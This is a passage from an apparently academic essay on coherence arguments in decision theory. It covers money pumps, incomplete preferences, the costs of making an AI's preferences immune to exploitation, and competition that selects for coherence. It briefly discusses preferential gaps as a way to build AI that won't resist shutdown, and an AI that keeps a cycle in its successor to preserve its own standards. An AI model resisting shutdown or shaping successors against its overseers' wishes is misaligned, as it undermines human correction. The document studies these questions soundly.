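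Surprises do more harm when the agent can't be sure of keeping what it holds. Suppose the owner swaps the egg for the album, and the collector then points to a clause in the contract that requires the owner to return the album and choose between the egg minus £100 and nothing. Both are worse than the egg, so the owner can no longer follow the policy. If the owner had known about the clause, they would have kept the egg.

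Chance can do this too, since a fire might destroy the album the next day. But a fire is as likely to destroy the egg, and its timing doesn't depend on when the owner swaps. It would be a remarkable coincidence if accidents repeatedly happened just after the choices they turned into losses. The collector can arrange such a pattern because he knows about the clause and the owner doesn't. The foresight assumption therefore matters much more if the agent has an adversary, especially one who knows more than it does.

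Thornley replies that an agent won't choose a worse option if it knows a better one is available. If it doesn't know, it may choose the worse one, but then it lost through ignorance, and the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. The collector's trick supports his reply. An owner who slightly prefers the album to the egg would fall for it just as easily, even with complete preferences, and both owners could avoid the loss by reading their contracts. The gap in the other owner's preferences does allow a similar trick in the other direction, starting with the album, which an owner who prefers the album would refuse. But the owner who prefers the album always accepts the original swap, whereas the owner with the gap may not.

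This is a good defence of the preferences, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will be safe. An agent surrounded by better-informed traders can lose a great deal, whether or not its preferences are complete.

### Petersen's rule and Wentworth's committee

Petersen (2023) proves the idea more generally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He calls an agent *invulnerable* if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain even when its preferences permit this. The two-step pump threatens only the second condition.

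Petersen's rule for such agents has two parts. First, at each point, the agent sets aside any plan it likes less than another available plan, and any plan it considers exactly as good as one it has set aside. Second, it avoids any remaining plan that was worse than one it could have chosen earlier. The second part resembles Thornley's policy. Petersen proves that the rule makes agents invulnerable, including under uncertainty, both when they reconsider their plans at every step and when they reason backwards from the end. For agents that reconsider at every step, he assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. He also proves that backward reasoning without the second part isn't enough, which fits what happened in Gustafsson's four offers. Anyone who thinks that past options should never matter will reject Petersen's rule for the same reason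 they reject Thornley's.

Petersen was answering John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that agents with incomplete preferences play dominated strategies. Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks of such an agent as a committee whose members each have a veto. It trades only when no member objects. Some made-up numbers show the difficulty. Two members share a pizza that is worth 1 to each of them. They are about to toss a coin. If it lands heads, someone will offer them a pizza worth 3 to the first member and 0 to the second. If it lands tails, the offer will be worth 0 to the first and 3 to the second. Whichever offer comes, one member will veto it. But before the toss, their expected values are:

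| Plan | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse either offer | 1 | 1 |
| Accept only after heads | 2 | 0.5 |
| Accept only after tails | 0.5 | 2 |
| Accept either offer | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both members would do better if they agreed in advance to accept whatever came. Wentworth concludes that an agent like this has a reason to commit to acting as if its preferences were more complete. This argument requires only a world with enough different opportunities, not an adversary, so it would be a serious problem for Thornley if it worked.

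However, the problem seems to be the veto. A committee that considers each offer only when it arrives will refuse both, but an agent that compares whole plans before the toss will see that refusing both is worse than accepting both. It will drop the plan to refuse both without changing any of its preferences, and will still have no preference among the other three plans. Thornley replies similarly that Wentworth's result applies when a far-sighted designer chooses preferences for a short-sighted agent. Wentworth also suspected that the counterexamples depended on small decision trees, in which most trades have no chance of happening. Petersen answers that his proofs make no assumption about the size of the tree.

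Wentworth then raised the subtler worry that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though its preferences were complete. If it accepts only after heads, for example, an observer could describe it as maximising a weighted sum in which the first member has more than twice the weight of the second. Thornley similarly grants that an agent that avoids the two-step money pump acts as if it were indifferent between the egg and the album and preferred both to the egg minus £100.

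Petersen thinks this confuses what an agent does with what it would have been willing to do. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay all along. Other choices can reveal the difference. Suppose an agent takes the album when it could have had the egg with £100. If it were indifferent between those options, it would have to choose the album with £100 over the egg with £100. An agent with a gap might choose either, so only the description that includes the gap fits both cases.

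He also considers agents that meet options they had never thought of. In the cases he analyses, the rule doesn't make the agent's choices any more complete if no new outcomes appear. If new outcomes do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how much more complete the choices can become. An agent may be completely wrong about what is coming, and even give zero probability to things that will happen, but it will still have done as well as its knowledge allowed. An agent with complete preferences would go wrong in the same kinds of situation.

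This didn't fully satisfy Wentworth. He cares about how agents behave, because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that won't resist being shut down. For that purpose, a gap is useful only if the agent keeps refusing to give anything up to get one option rather than the other. Another commenter gave a case where it might not. An agent holds A and can't compare it with B, but knows that it can later trade B for an improved version of A. Petersen's rule then won't let it settle for A, so it will reliably give up A for B, as if it preferred B. Petersen replies, correctly, that the agent still has no preference between the final outcomes left to it, B and the improved A, but someone who watched only the first trade would see no sign of a gap.

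The coherence argument has a partial reply to this. If an agent plans its whole life as one long series of choices, its behaviour may well fit some complete set of preferences. But the agent could have picked a different plan that fitted a different set, and nobody could have worked out which set it would be just from knowing that the agent avoids dominated strategies.

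## When exploitability leads to actual losses, and what immunity costs

Thornley attacks the first step of the coherence argument, the claim that violating any of the four axioms makes an agent exploitable. Bales also rejects the second step, the forecast that advanced AI agents will not be exploitable. The usual case for this forecast is that people will work hard to make AI systems capable. Engineers will improve them, firms will keep the best and drop the rest, and AI systems will help train their successors. If exploitable preferences make a system less capable, this work should remove them. Bales accepts that it will probably make AI less exploitable than it would otherwise be. But he thinks full immunity probably wouldn't be worth what an agent would have to give up for it, because it prevents fewer losses than people suppose.

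### When a trader can profit

Bales writes that there are "no benefits to being immune to purely hypothetical exploitation". An agent loses something to a trader only if the trader knows its preferences, wants to exploit them, and can supply the goods. If an AI has cyclic preferences involving a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them. The dean could take $60 from the candidate because he knew what the candidate preferred and had all three posts to give.

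Knowledge may be the hardest of these to obtain. Suppose a mathematical statement is provable, and an agent will sell for 50p a ticket that pays £1 if the statement is true. Anyone who has the proof can take 50p from the agent for certain. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, making a book against someone may require knowing a very complicated logical truth, and perhaps no bookie knows it.

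Immunity therefore depends partly on who the trader is. One speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* mentions theorems under which a system acts like an agent if you can't pump resources out of it. The other speaker would call such a system only "agent-like with respect to you", since a cleverer trader might still be able to pump resources out of it. So an AI that no human can exploit might still lose to another AI. Bales raises this possibility in a footnote but doesn't explore it.

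Even a trader who knows about an odd preference may be unable to profit from it. Bales imagines an AI that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, and so would pay a fixed sum to remove any chance of it, however small. This preference violates continuity. A swindler might promise the AI an infinite benefit for £100. But the AI has other uses for £100, some of which also have a tiny chance of doing infinite good. It should pay the swindler only if his promise offers a better chance than any of these, which is unlikely because he is probably lying.

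We can put these conditions into a simple calculation:

expected loss = number of encounters × chance that the trades line up × loss per cycle

The agent, or whoever is responsible for it, should compare this with the cost of repairing the preferences. Suppose a firm uses software to manage its storage. The software prefers warehouse A to warehouse B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £10 each time it moves to one it prefers. An engineer could remove the cycle for £200. With invented figures, the sums might be:

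| | Encounters a year | Chance of a full cycle | Loss per cycle | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A broker who knows about the cycle | 50 | 80% | £30 | £1,200 |
| Landlords who know nothing about it | 50 | 1% | £30 | £15 |

The repair pays for itself in two months with the hostile broker and in more than 13 years without him. I kept the number of encounters and the fee the same in both rows, but a real broker could also raise them by coming back more often and charging as much as the software would pay.

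Even the broker's takings have a limit. If the firm's accountant notices the odd moves after five rounds and sacks him, the broker will have taken only £150, less than the repair would have cost. Rival brokers might also undercut his fee. People seem to limit their losses in similar ways. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), searched 107 articles and found no demonstration of anyone being continually exploited through cyclic choices, though they warn that a lack of evidence of harm isn't evidence that there is none.

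### Losses with no exploiter

Bales notes that events can lead an agent through a bad sequence of choices without any exploiter. An agent that doesn't look ahead refuses offers that come in the wrong order and waits, so this can happen without a remarkable coincidence.

Suppose that every month the software is offered one of the three warehouses, picked at random, for a £10 fee. In A it accepts only C, in C only B, and in B only A. It therefore accepts one offer in three on average, and takes an average of nine months to return to where it started. A broker who chose the order of the offers could bring it back in three months, so with random offers the software still loses money, but a third as fast.

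Most agents are protected because they can't keep reversing their choices. Leases last for years, and someone who swaps an apple for a banana usually eats the banana. Omohundro's driver can keep circling because the roads are always open. An agent with foresight is safer, since it will rarely happen by chance that the agent is asked to pay for what it already owns and also knows which offers will follow if it refuses.

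Some waste can't be exploited by any trader. In an online discussion of coherence theorems, one participant gave the example of the bacterium *E. coli*, which can't sign contracts or choose between arbitrary trades. Any resources it wastes probably end up as heat, and another agent would have to rebuild its metabolism to capture them. The participant therefore prefers to ask whether a system could do better in one respect without doing worse in another, regardless of whether anyone could profit from the difference.

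Another participant replied that other organisms arguably do exploit the bacterium's wastefulness, and that this pressure could make later generations more coherent even if no single bacterium changes. The participant admitted that this felt like a way of rescuing the theory, and it does seem to stretch the word "exploit". A rival that uses the available sugar more efficiently may outgrow the wasteful bacterium, but it would do so even if the two only shared a food supply. That is competition, and it can put an organism at a disadvantage for any kind of inefficiency, including kinds that involve no inconsistency.

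Without a trader, it can also be hard to tell whether an agent has lost anything. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. As with Maurice's holidays, redescribing the outcomes removes the cycle. Perhaps the agent wanted a banana first, then a carrot, then an apple, and spent three pence to get them in that order. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives a positive value to each thing the agent does and zero to everything else. Somebody else's profit doesn't show that the agent lost either, since a taxi firm also profits from tourists who enjoy the ride. We need some independent idea of what the agent values before we can call the three pence a loss.

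Bales concludes that the risk from events justifies only limited immunity, against the sequences likely to arise naturally. A group of 100 options contains 161,700 sets of three, and any of them might contain a cycle. An adversary can search for one cycle to exploit, so an agent that wants to be safe from every adversary must avoid cycles in all of these sets. An agent that faces only chance events can ignore the sets it will hardly ever meet.

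### Boards and governments

Successful organisations can be exploitable too. Many company boards decide by majority vote, although they operate in ruthless markets. Bales imagines a board of three, whose members might rank three plans like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Alice, Bob and Carol each rank X, Y and Z transitively, but their majority votes form a cycle. Alice and Bob outvote Carol to prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice to prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice outvote Bob to prefer Z to X. Bales infers that either such cycles do boards little harm in practice or majority voting has benefits that make up for the harm.

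The chair can manipulate the board into any result by choosing the order of votes. If the board votes between two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the plan left until last always wins. But this happens only once, whereas a money pump would require the board to keep reopening the question and pay for each change. A board that treats its decisions as settled won't do that.

A democracy's preferences can also be cyclic. One government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. If one government commissions a railway, the next cancels it and a third revives it, the country pays for every change, and only some of the money goes to contractors who profit from the changes. Dictators also change their minds and get replaced, but Bales thinks the problem is likely to be worse where elections are frequent.

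He offers these examples as suggestive, not decisive, and they support little more than that. They show that an exploitable organisation can survive strong competition. But a board has to combine several people's views, and it might lose a lot by letting one of them make every decision. An AI with a single designer may be able to remove its cycles without a comparable loss.

### Other ways to take advantage of an agent

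Most exploitation in ordinary life doesn't depend on cyclic preferences. Employers use economic power, fraudsters give their victims false information, investors profit from knowing more than others, and states threaten to invade. All these methods work on agents that satisfy the four axioms. Bales argues that someone who wants to exploit an AI can therefore switch to another method if its preferences turn out to be coherent.

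The benefit of the repair is therefore only the difference between what the exploiter takes before it and what he takes afterwards. Suppose that once the engineer has removed the cycle, the broker starts lying about rents and gets £900 a year that way. The repair then saves £300 a year instead of £1,200, so it is still worth its £200 cost, but not by much.

Bales grants that the benefit isn't zero, since some exploiters won't switch. One reason they might not is that fraud and threats are usually illegal, whereas the broker who exploits the cycle needn't lie to anybody, because he only sells the software what it wants at a price it accepts. Removing the cycle would at least force him to choose between giving up the exploitation and taking a legal risk.

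### What immunity costs

The firm could also have spent the £200 on something else. Bales points out that developers could put the effort of making an AI's preferences coherent into improving, for example, its understanding of the stock market, which would protect it from better-informed investors. If better negotiation would save the firm £400 a year on rent, the engineer should work on that before removing a cycle that costs £15. This tradeoff might disappear if developers had enough resources to make every worthwhile improvement, though Bales notes that they may never have that much.

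Immunity to exploitation also requires computation, but the amount is easy to exaggerate. Arkes and colleagues imagine a person who knows 150 people and holds 20 beliefs about each of them. Checking these 3,000 beliefs for consistency two at a time would mean comparing 4,498,500 pairs. At one second a pair and eight hours a day, this would take about 156 days, though they say it would take over six years. A computer could do it very quickly if each comparison were simple.

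Beliefs can be consistent in pairs but not all together. Someone might believe that it will rain or snow, that it won't rain, and that it won't snow. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. Finding such conflicts in a large set of beliefs can be far harder than comparing pairs. Arkes and colleagues cite a proof that reasoning in networks of probabilities is NP-hard, which means computer scientists expect no method to be fast in every case.

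Maximising expected utility raises similar difficulties. If an agent describes the world by ten yes-or-no facts, there are 1,024 possible states. With fifty facts there are about a thousand trillion, and adding up the utilities one state at a time becomes impractical. Acting only *as if* it had done the sum doesn't obviously help, because an agent that always made the right choice would have solved the same problem in some other way. Some utility functions are hard to apply even to a single outcome. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives the example of a preference for road networks on which a salesperson could visit every town for less than a certain cost. A person could have this preference, but checking whether a given network satisfied it would take a great deal of computation.

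Bales doesn't think these difficulties rule out an agent that comes close to maximising expected utility. It could use a rougher description of the world, or a method that gives approximately the right answer. Avoiding cycles can take very little computation. If the software scored each warehouse by its floor area and always preferred the larger one, its preferences would never form a cycle, but it might rent a large warehouse with a leaking roof. Being consistent while also taking account of everything that matters takes much more computation, and an agent with limited computing power may do better to accept a few inconsistencies.

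Keeping preferences consistent may get harder as agents become more intelligent. An agent that distinguishes 100 options instead of 10 has 161,700 sets of three to keep in order instead of 120. Bales mentions evidence that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms, and suggests that humans may have more trouble because their preferences respond to finer distinctions. He doesn't consider this decisive. A more intelligent agent is also better at finding its mistakes, and it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

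The last drawback of immunity he describes arises when an AI trains its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these. If it prefers A to C instead, it may pay a penny to swap C for A, and the original AI will think its successor paid to make things worse. So the original AI has a reason, by its own standards, not to remove the cycle. This assumes that it cares which outcomes come about, not just what it gets itself.

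The objection has some force, but leaving the cycle in place also has a drawback by the AI's own standards. A trader could lead the successor from A back to A and leave it three pence poorer, and the AI prefers A with the three pence. The AI could also choose which of the three preferences to give up, and would presumably choose the one least likely to matter. Whether the repair is worth it depends on how often the successor will face the comparison affected by the change and how often it will meet someone who can exploit the cycle.

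Even if immunity were useful to almost every agent, it wouldn't follow that almost every agent would acquire it. Thorstad makes this point about power in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent that would benefit from coherent preferences may have to sacrifice other goals to get them.

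### The weaker forecast

Bales concludes, more modestly, that pressure to make AI capable will push it towards resembling an agent immune to exploitation, especially in situations it often meets, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk. The AI might then behave like an expected utility maximiser in most of its dealings with humans, or in situations like those it met in training, but not everywhere.

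Such immunity can be narrow, because betting losses give an agent a reason to be consistent when it bets but much less reason to be consistent elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent that must post odds and accept whatever bets an opponent chooses at those odds. If the opponent wants to make as much money as possible, the agent with the inconsistent rain credences will soon be bankrupt. It should change one of its ticket prices, but it can do that without changing its beliefs. If it is free to refuse bets, it may not need to change even its prices.

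That is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to predict what advanced AI will do in unfamiliar situations. As Thorstad notes, many arguments that AI systems will pursue power assume we can model them as optimising for goals, often by maximising expected utility. The weaker forecast supports this assumption best where an AI has had plenty of practice or faces a determined exploiter. And even a perfect expected utility maximiser could do almost anything, depending on its utility function. Bales therefore thinks we would also need to know something about what AI systems are likely to value, perhaps by studying how developers train them.

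The strongest reason to expect more than limited immunity is that an adversary might be able to read an AI's code, which Bales says could make exploitation more likely. Reading the code might not reveal much, since even current systems are hard to interpret, but someone with a working copy could ask it to choose between each pair of options. With 100 options there are 4,950 pairs, so if the copy answered consistently, 4,950 questions would reveal every cycle. Trying this on a human shopkeeper would take weeks and arouse suspicion, whereas the owner of the original AI might never know.

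Copying also lowers the cost of repair per firm. If 10,000 firms use the same storage software, a cycle that costs each of them £15 a year costs them £150,000 a year in total, and an adversary who finds it can use it against all of them. But the engineer has to remove it only once. A repair whose cost one firm would take 13 years to recover could then be worth making even if no hostile broker ever appeared, provided it didn't make every copy slower or worse at choosing warehouses.

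## How incoherent agents might be corrected or outcompeted

Even a repair that would pay for itself doesn't happen on its own. Somebody has to notice the loss and change the agent, or else agents without the fault have to take its place. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways this could happen:

1. The agent has an incentive to reform its own preferences.
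2. The people or processes that produce the agent have an incentive to make it more coherent. This covers both deliberate design and training that selects for success.
3. Coherent agents have an advantage when they compete with incoherent ones.

Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, thinks of these incentives as forces that push agents towards coherence, though other forces may be stronger.

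### The gym membership

Grace was answering Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, which starts from the point made earlier that any behaviour maximises some utility function, even that of a robot twitching on the floor. So if we know only that an agent is coherent, we can't rule out any behaviour.

Grace replies that an agent isn't coherent just because an outsider can find a utility function to fit its behaviour. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership at $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership, which adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 weekly discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for evenings only, wasting $52 a year compared with the ordinary $5 membership.

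Suppose the assistant only wants its user to have a good membership and to keep their money. When it upgraded, it treated morning classes as worth at least $2 a week, yet it gave them up for $1 when it took the discount. It is wasting money by its own standards, so it has a reason to change. This is true even though an outsider could describe its purchases as coherent by supposing that it wanted exactly this sequence or enjoys agreeing with salespeople.

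She makes the same point with two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will agree to the other's plan. An observer sees two stationary cars, but only the second couple has a reason to settle their disagreement and drive off.

Grace also guesses that if an agent is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls, such reforms will probably lead it to settle on a price of about twelve. It is much less likely to develop a strong preference for one particular sequence of red and blue purchases. So although Shah's twitching robot is possible, an agent that starts with ordinary wants is unlikely to turn into one.

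Shah largely accepts this. In the comments on Grace's post, he says he was disputing the inference from "this system is intelligent" to "this system has goals". The force Grace describes applies only to an agent that already has some goals, and might make the agent pursue them more consistently. Shah and Grace also agree that nobody knows how strong this force is. It might become substantial as soon as an agent has any goals, or stay weak until the agent is almost fully coherent.

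### Whether an agent would reform itself

Grace is also the main author of AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which lists roughly four conditions for an agent to correct its own incoherence:

- It can detect the incoherence.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for it to make the problem a priority.
- The possibility of loss motivates it to become coherent.
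- It is able to change its own preferences.

The gym assistant could fail any of these. It may never compare the last membership with the first, it may have more urgent things to do than save $52 a year, or its designers may not have given it a way to change how it values things.

The third condition isn't trivial. The assistant considered each purchase an improvement, so it could conclude that the whole series was an improvement and that paying $6 for less access is good. Grace says it isn't clear whether a truly incoherent agent should want to reform by its own standards, although she guesses that such agents often do. In the gym case, the assistant has a fairly good reason to distrust the series. The original membership was cheaper and allowed more visits than the final one, so the assistant can compare them without judging what morning classes are worth. In the case of the candidate and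 the three academic posts, it is much less obvious which preference to give up.

Even an agent that recognises the loss may not mind it much. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that an expected utility maximiser would find small avoidable losses intolerable, but an agent that isn't yet one has no reason to agree. Such an agent might also fear that writing its values down as a utility function would leave some out, and that its improved self would then sacrifice those.

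Human history suggests that the forces pushing agents toward coherence can be weak. People still make the inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. Grace doesn't think this settles much, because computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans that long. How fast an agent reforms depends on how easily it can change itself, and this may be far easier for a program than for a person. Other forces may also have favored incoherence in humans, since some hypocrisy can help a social animal. She concludes, "We don't know how strong such forces are", and AI Impacts allows that the forces toward coherence may be so weak "as to be often irrelevant".

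### Correction by makers and training

An agent's makers can correct it even if it has no wish to change. But they care about what the agent does for them, which isn't the same as coherence. Grace describes an AI that pays more for red balls on Tuesdays. This may be coherent, since the AI can treat a red ball on a Tuesday and one on a Wednesday as different goods. But if its user would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the user will want to change it. By the same reasoning, the user may leave an incoherent AI alone if its incoherence never affects anything they want.

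Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives the best case for expecting makers and training to remove incoherence, and sets out Yudkowsky's argument in detail. (Arbital was a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI alignment.) If an AI spends $150 on taxis and ends up where it started, its programmers will see the waste without knowing any theorems or objecting to irrationality as such. A training process that rewards success will also tend to weaken whatever led to the trip. Strong and general enough optimisation should therefore remove every incoherence that is wasteful, simple enough for humans to predict, and easy enough to fix.

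Arbital concedes that some predictable incoherence might survive because it does the agent no damage, and so isn't worth even a little computing power to remove. This exception is meant for incoherence that no trader could ever turn into a loss. But if training responds only to losses that occur, it also leaves in place preferences that a trader could exploit but never has.

A designer who looks for possible losses in advance could close some of this gap. An AI that inspects itself, as Omohundro expects, could also do so, but only if it meets the four conditions above.

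### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that we know what we are predicting when we say that a real agent will become coherent. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), he notes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to an agent's preferences at a single moment, including preferences between options it will never face. Yudkowsky's prediction is about an agent's visible behaviour over time, and we have to decide what counts as an outcome before we can apply the axioms to that behaviour.

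If we count whole histories of the universe as outcomes, no behaviour is incoherent. An agent that keeps circling the San Francisco Bay, like Omohundro's driver, may simply prefer histories in which it travels in a circle.

Or we could count snapshots of the world at a single instant. On this definition, a coherent agent has a fixed value for each snapshot. It always takes the action with the best expected consequences, adding up the values of the snapshots that follow. The round trip now looks wasteful, but Ngo finds three problems with the definition:

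- No coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. Ngo thinks this matters least, because a very capable agent would probably protect its utility function from change.
- The definition excludes reasonable goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and no single snapshot would show whether they had succeeded.
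- An agent never returns to exactly the same snapshot. After the trip it is older, has new memories and may be sunburnt. Every choice is therefore between new outcomes, so no series of choices can reveal a cycle.

We could ignore the sunburn and treat both visits to San Francisco as the same outcome, but this relies on human opinions about which differences matter, and the theorems don't require an agent to share them. Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead talk about "goal-directedness", which is openly a matter of judgement. In a later note, he says he is no longer confident that his two definitions are useful, but he stands by the post's overall argument.

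In a 2021 comment on Grace's post, Ngo argued that her appeal to what goes on inside an agent doesn't avoid the problem, because she never gives a satisfactory account of what the internal preferences are. The closest she comes is a footnote suggesting that something counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes, which again defines preferences by behaviour. Ngo thinks we need to explain what it would mean for a real agent to be a coherent expected utility maximiser before we look for a stronger argument that advanced AI will be coherent. He says he doesn't know what it means to claim that agents have reason to become expected utility maximisers, and doesn't think anyone else does, but he isn't arguing that the claim is false.

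He compares expected utility to health points in a computer game. A character loses health points when injured and dies when none are left. One could prove theorems about these games, for example that having more health points is always good. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, so something in them must resemble health points. But this doesn't tell us what a person's health points are, or whether a given treatment would increase them.

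Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that a theorem about health points could be very valuable if it showed doctors how to decide which patients to treat first, even without a full definition of "damage". Ngo agreed it might help doctors set priorities, but said it wouldn't help anyone build an artificial liver. A designer told to give the liver as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells or metabolism. He thinks people who reason about how to design an AI in terms of utilities are making the same mistake.

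Ngo's objection seems right about the end point, but it is weaker against the idea that there is a force toward coherence. The user of the gym assistant can see that $6 is buying less than $5 did without having a definition of coherence. A maker can correct that fault, and a rival without it can do better. The objection does undermine the further claim that an agent corrected in this way, one loss at a time, will end up with something we could call its utility function.

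Ngo's complaint differs from Thornley's and came years earlier. Thornley argues that an agent can violate completeness without losing anything. Ngo asks what the axioms mean for a real agent, and that question would remain even if every violation led to a loss.

Ngo has since suggested another way for values to become more coherent, which doesn't depend on losses. *Value systematization* describes agents that come to see their existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. A utilitarian, for example, treats honesty and loyalty as ways of increasing welfare. Training neural networks favours simple solutions, so it might systematise the values of an AI that nobody had ever exploited. But an agent also has a reason to preserve the values it already has. People also vary in how much they systematise their values, and rarely feel any need to systematise their tastes in food. In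 *Coalitional agency*, Ngo imagines an agent's goals bargaining with one another, so that goals acquired early can keep some influence as the agent gets smarter.

Such a bargain needn't produce an expected utility maximiser. Ngo gives the example of two parties who each value cake in proportion to how much they get. If they merge into an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it will give all the cake to the party with the greater weight. If the weights are equal, it won't care who gets the cake. It can't prefer an even split on grounds of fairness, although an even split may be the only deal both parties would have accepted.

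### Replicators and leaks

Competition could remove incoherent agents without anyone correcting them. In *Agency and Coherence*, David Udell imagines a population of replicators, which copy themselves and respond to their surroundings with random reflexes. One replicator turns situation A into B, B into C and C back into A, so it makes no progress. Another reaches a useful situation by a wasteful route. The few that never undo their own work are more likely to reach situations that help them reproduce, so they leave more copies.

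At first, the surroundings are lifeless, and an incoherent replicator loses out only when it happens to meet a trap. Once coherent replicators are common, they can seek out incoherent ones and exploit them, which increases the pressure to be coherent. Applying this to AI, Udell notes that developers generally train each model alone, so it faces less pressure than it would among scheming rivals. But he thinks even gentle pressure adds up with enough training.

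How quickly it adds up depends on how often the traps appear. Suppose two agents start with equal holdings and do equally well in every other way, but a money pump takes 1% of one agent's holdings each period. After n periods, that agent has 0.99ⁿ times as much as its rival. If it meets the pump only once in 1,000 periods on average, its average loss per period falls to 0.001%. The table gives its average holdings as a share of its rival's:

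| Periods | Pump in every period | Pump once in 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | Almost nothing | 90.5% |

With the rare pump, about nine agents in ten would get through the first 100 periods without meeting it at all.

Luck would easily hide such a small difference. Suppose luck shifts the ratio between the two agents' holdings by about 1% each period, in a random direction. After 100 periods, luck will typically have shifted the ratio by about 10%, compared with 0.1% for the rare pump. The pump's effect grows steadily while luck partly cancels out, but it would take about a million periods for the pump's effect to match the typical effect of luck.

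As Bales argues, an agent may also have to spend resources to be coherent. If the coherent agent spends 0.01% of its holdings each period on the extra computation, it spends ten times what its rival loses to the rare money pump. After 10,000 periods, it would have about 41% as much as the incoherent agent.

A commenter on *Agency and Coherence* gives a similar example involving speed. A coherent agent takes one unit of time for each step of a task, while its rival takes 0.99 units but makes a mistake on 1% of steps. If one mistake loses the race, the faster agent's chance of winning a 68-step task is 0.99⁶⁸, or 50.5%, and it falls below half at 69 steps. So the less coherent agent usually wins short races and loses long ones. The commenter adds that this calculation no longer applies once coherent agents exist that can exploit the others, but that such agents have to evolve first.

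A trader who keeps coming back, as the warehouse broker could, would move an agent from the right-hand column of the table towards the middle one without changing the agent's preferences.

### Leaks and missed gains

Even strong competition might remove only some kinds of incoherence. Wentworth and Nate Soares, another AI alignment researcher, disagree about this in the dialogue on markets mentioned earlier, which Soares based on a real conversation. They agree that to be a utility maximiser, an agent must take sure gains as well as avoid losing resources to a money pump. Suppose an agent refuses to swap a mushroom for a pepper, and also refuses to swap a pepper for two mushrooms. It has lost nothing, but accepting both offers would have left it with one more mushroom.

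Wentworth thinks competition explains why systems that hold valuable resources are hard to pump, since a system that anyone could pump would soon lose them. He sees no equally compelling reason for a system to avoid path-dependent preferences, which depend on how it reached its present state. For instance, whether a market accepts a large trade can depend on which members have ended up with the goods, even if prices are the same.

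A market can also miss a sure gain. Suppose someone offers to take one pepper from Alice and give two mushrooms to Bob, and Alice objects. Someone else offers to give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob, and Bob objects. The market refuses both offers, although together they would give Alice two more peppers and leave Bob with as many mushrooms as before.

Soares replies that if Alice and Bob were clever and wanted more goods, they would accept both offers, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each of them one pepper richer. Wentworth says this changes his mind somewhat, but he doubts that the pancreas and the thalamus will make side deals over the body's energy supply. Soares accepts that many existing systems are even worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps, but he does not expect this of an AI powerful enough to matter most for safety.

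Wentworth seems right that competition removes leaks more reliably than missed gains, but missed gains aren't harmless. If a rival takes a 1% gain every period and an agent always misses it, the agent will have 37% of the rival's holdings after 100 periods, about the same as if it had leaked 1% every period. But a leak also attracts traders who want to make it bigger. Nobody profits in the same way from keeping Alice and Bob apart, and someone who helps them make a deal might earn a fee. A missed gain therefore puts an agent at a disadvantage mainly when a rival takes the gain.

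### What selection needs

Losses can select for coherence only if agents differ in how coherent they are. If 10,000 firms all use the same storage software, they all have the same cycle. They may lose a great deal of money, but none of them has a more coherent version that could outcompete the others.

New agents must also resemble the ones they replace. Udell's replicators pass on their reflexes by copying themselves, but a firm may train the next version of its software from scratch. Whether the new version has the cycle may then have little to do with whether the old one did.

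Finally, the losses must come often enough, and must affect which agents people keep or copy. The gym assistant's mistake costs its user $52 a year, but its developer loses nothing unless users notice and leave. Even users who notice may stay if the assistant is much better than its rivals at writing emails. It may then become the most popular assistant, and its mistake about gyms will spread with it.

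These requirements are easier to meet if agents compete directly for the same resources. *AI prediction case study 5* also says the case for reform is strongest in a highly competitive environment. But it acknowledges that a group of agents might all agree to give up full rationality to maintain cohesion. If they also didn't exploit one another, their incoherence could last as long as no outsider arrived.

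### Patches

Frequent losses give people a reason to stop them, and there may be an easier way to do that than making an agent coherent. A commenter on Grace's post, romeostevensit, suggests that a creature might install "a cheap hack" against the particular pump it keeps meeting. This would leave less reason for deeper reform.

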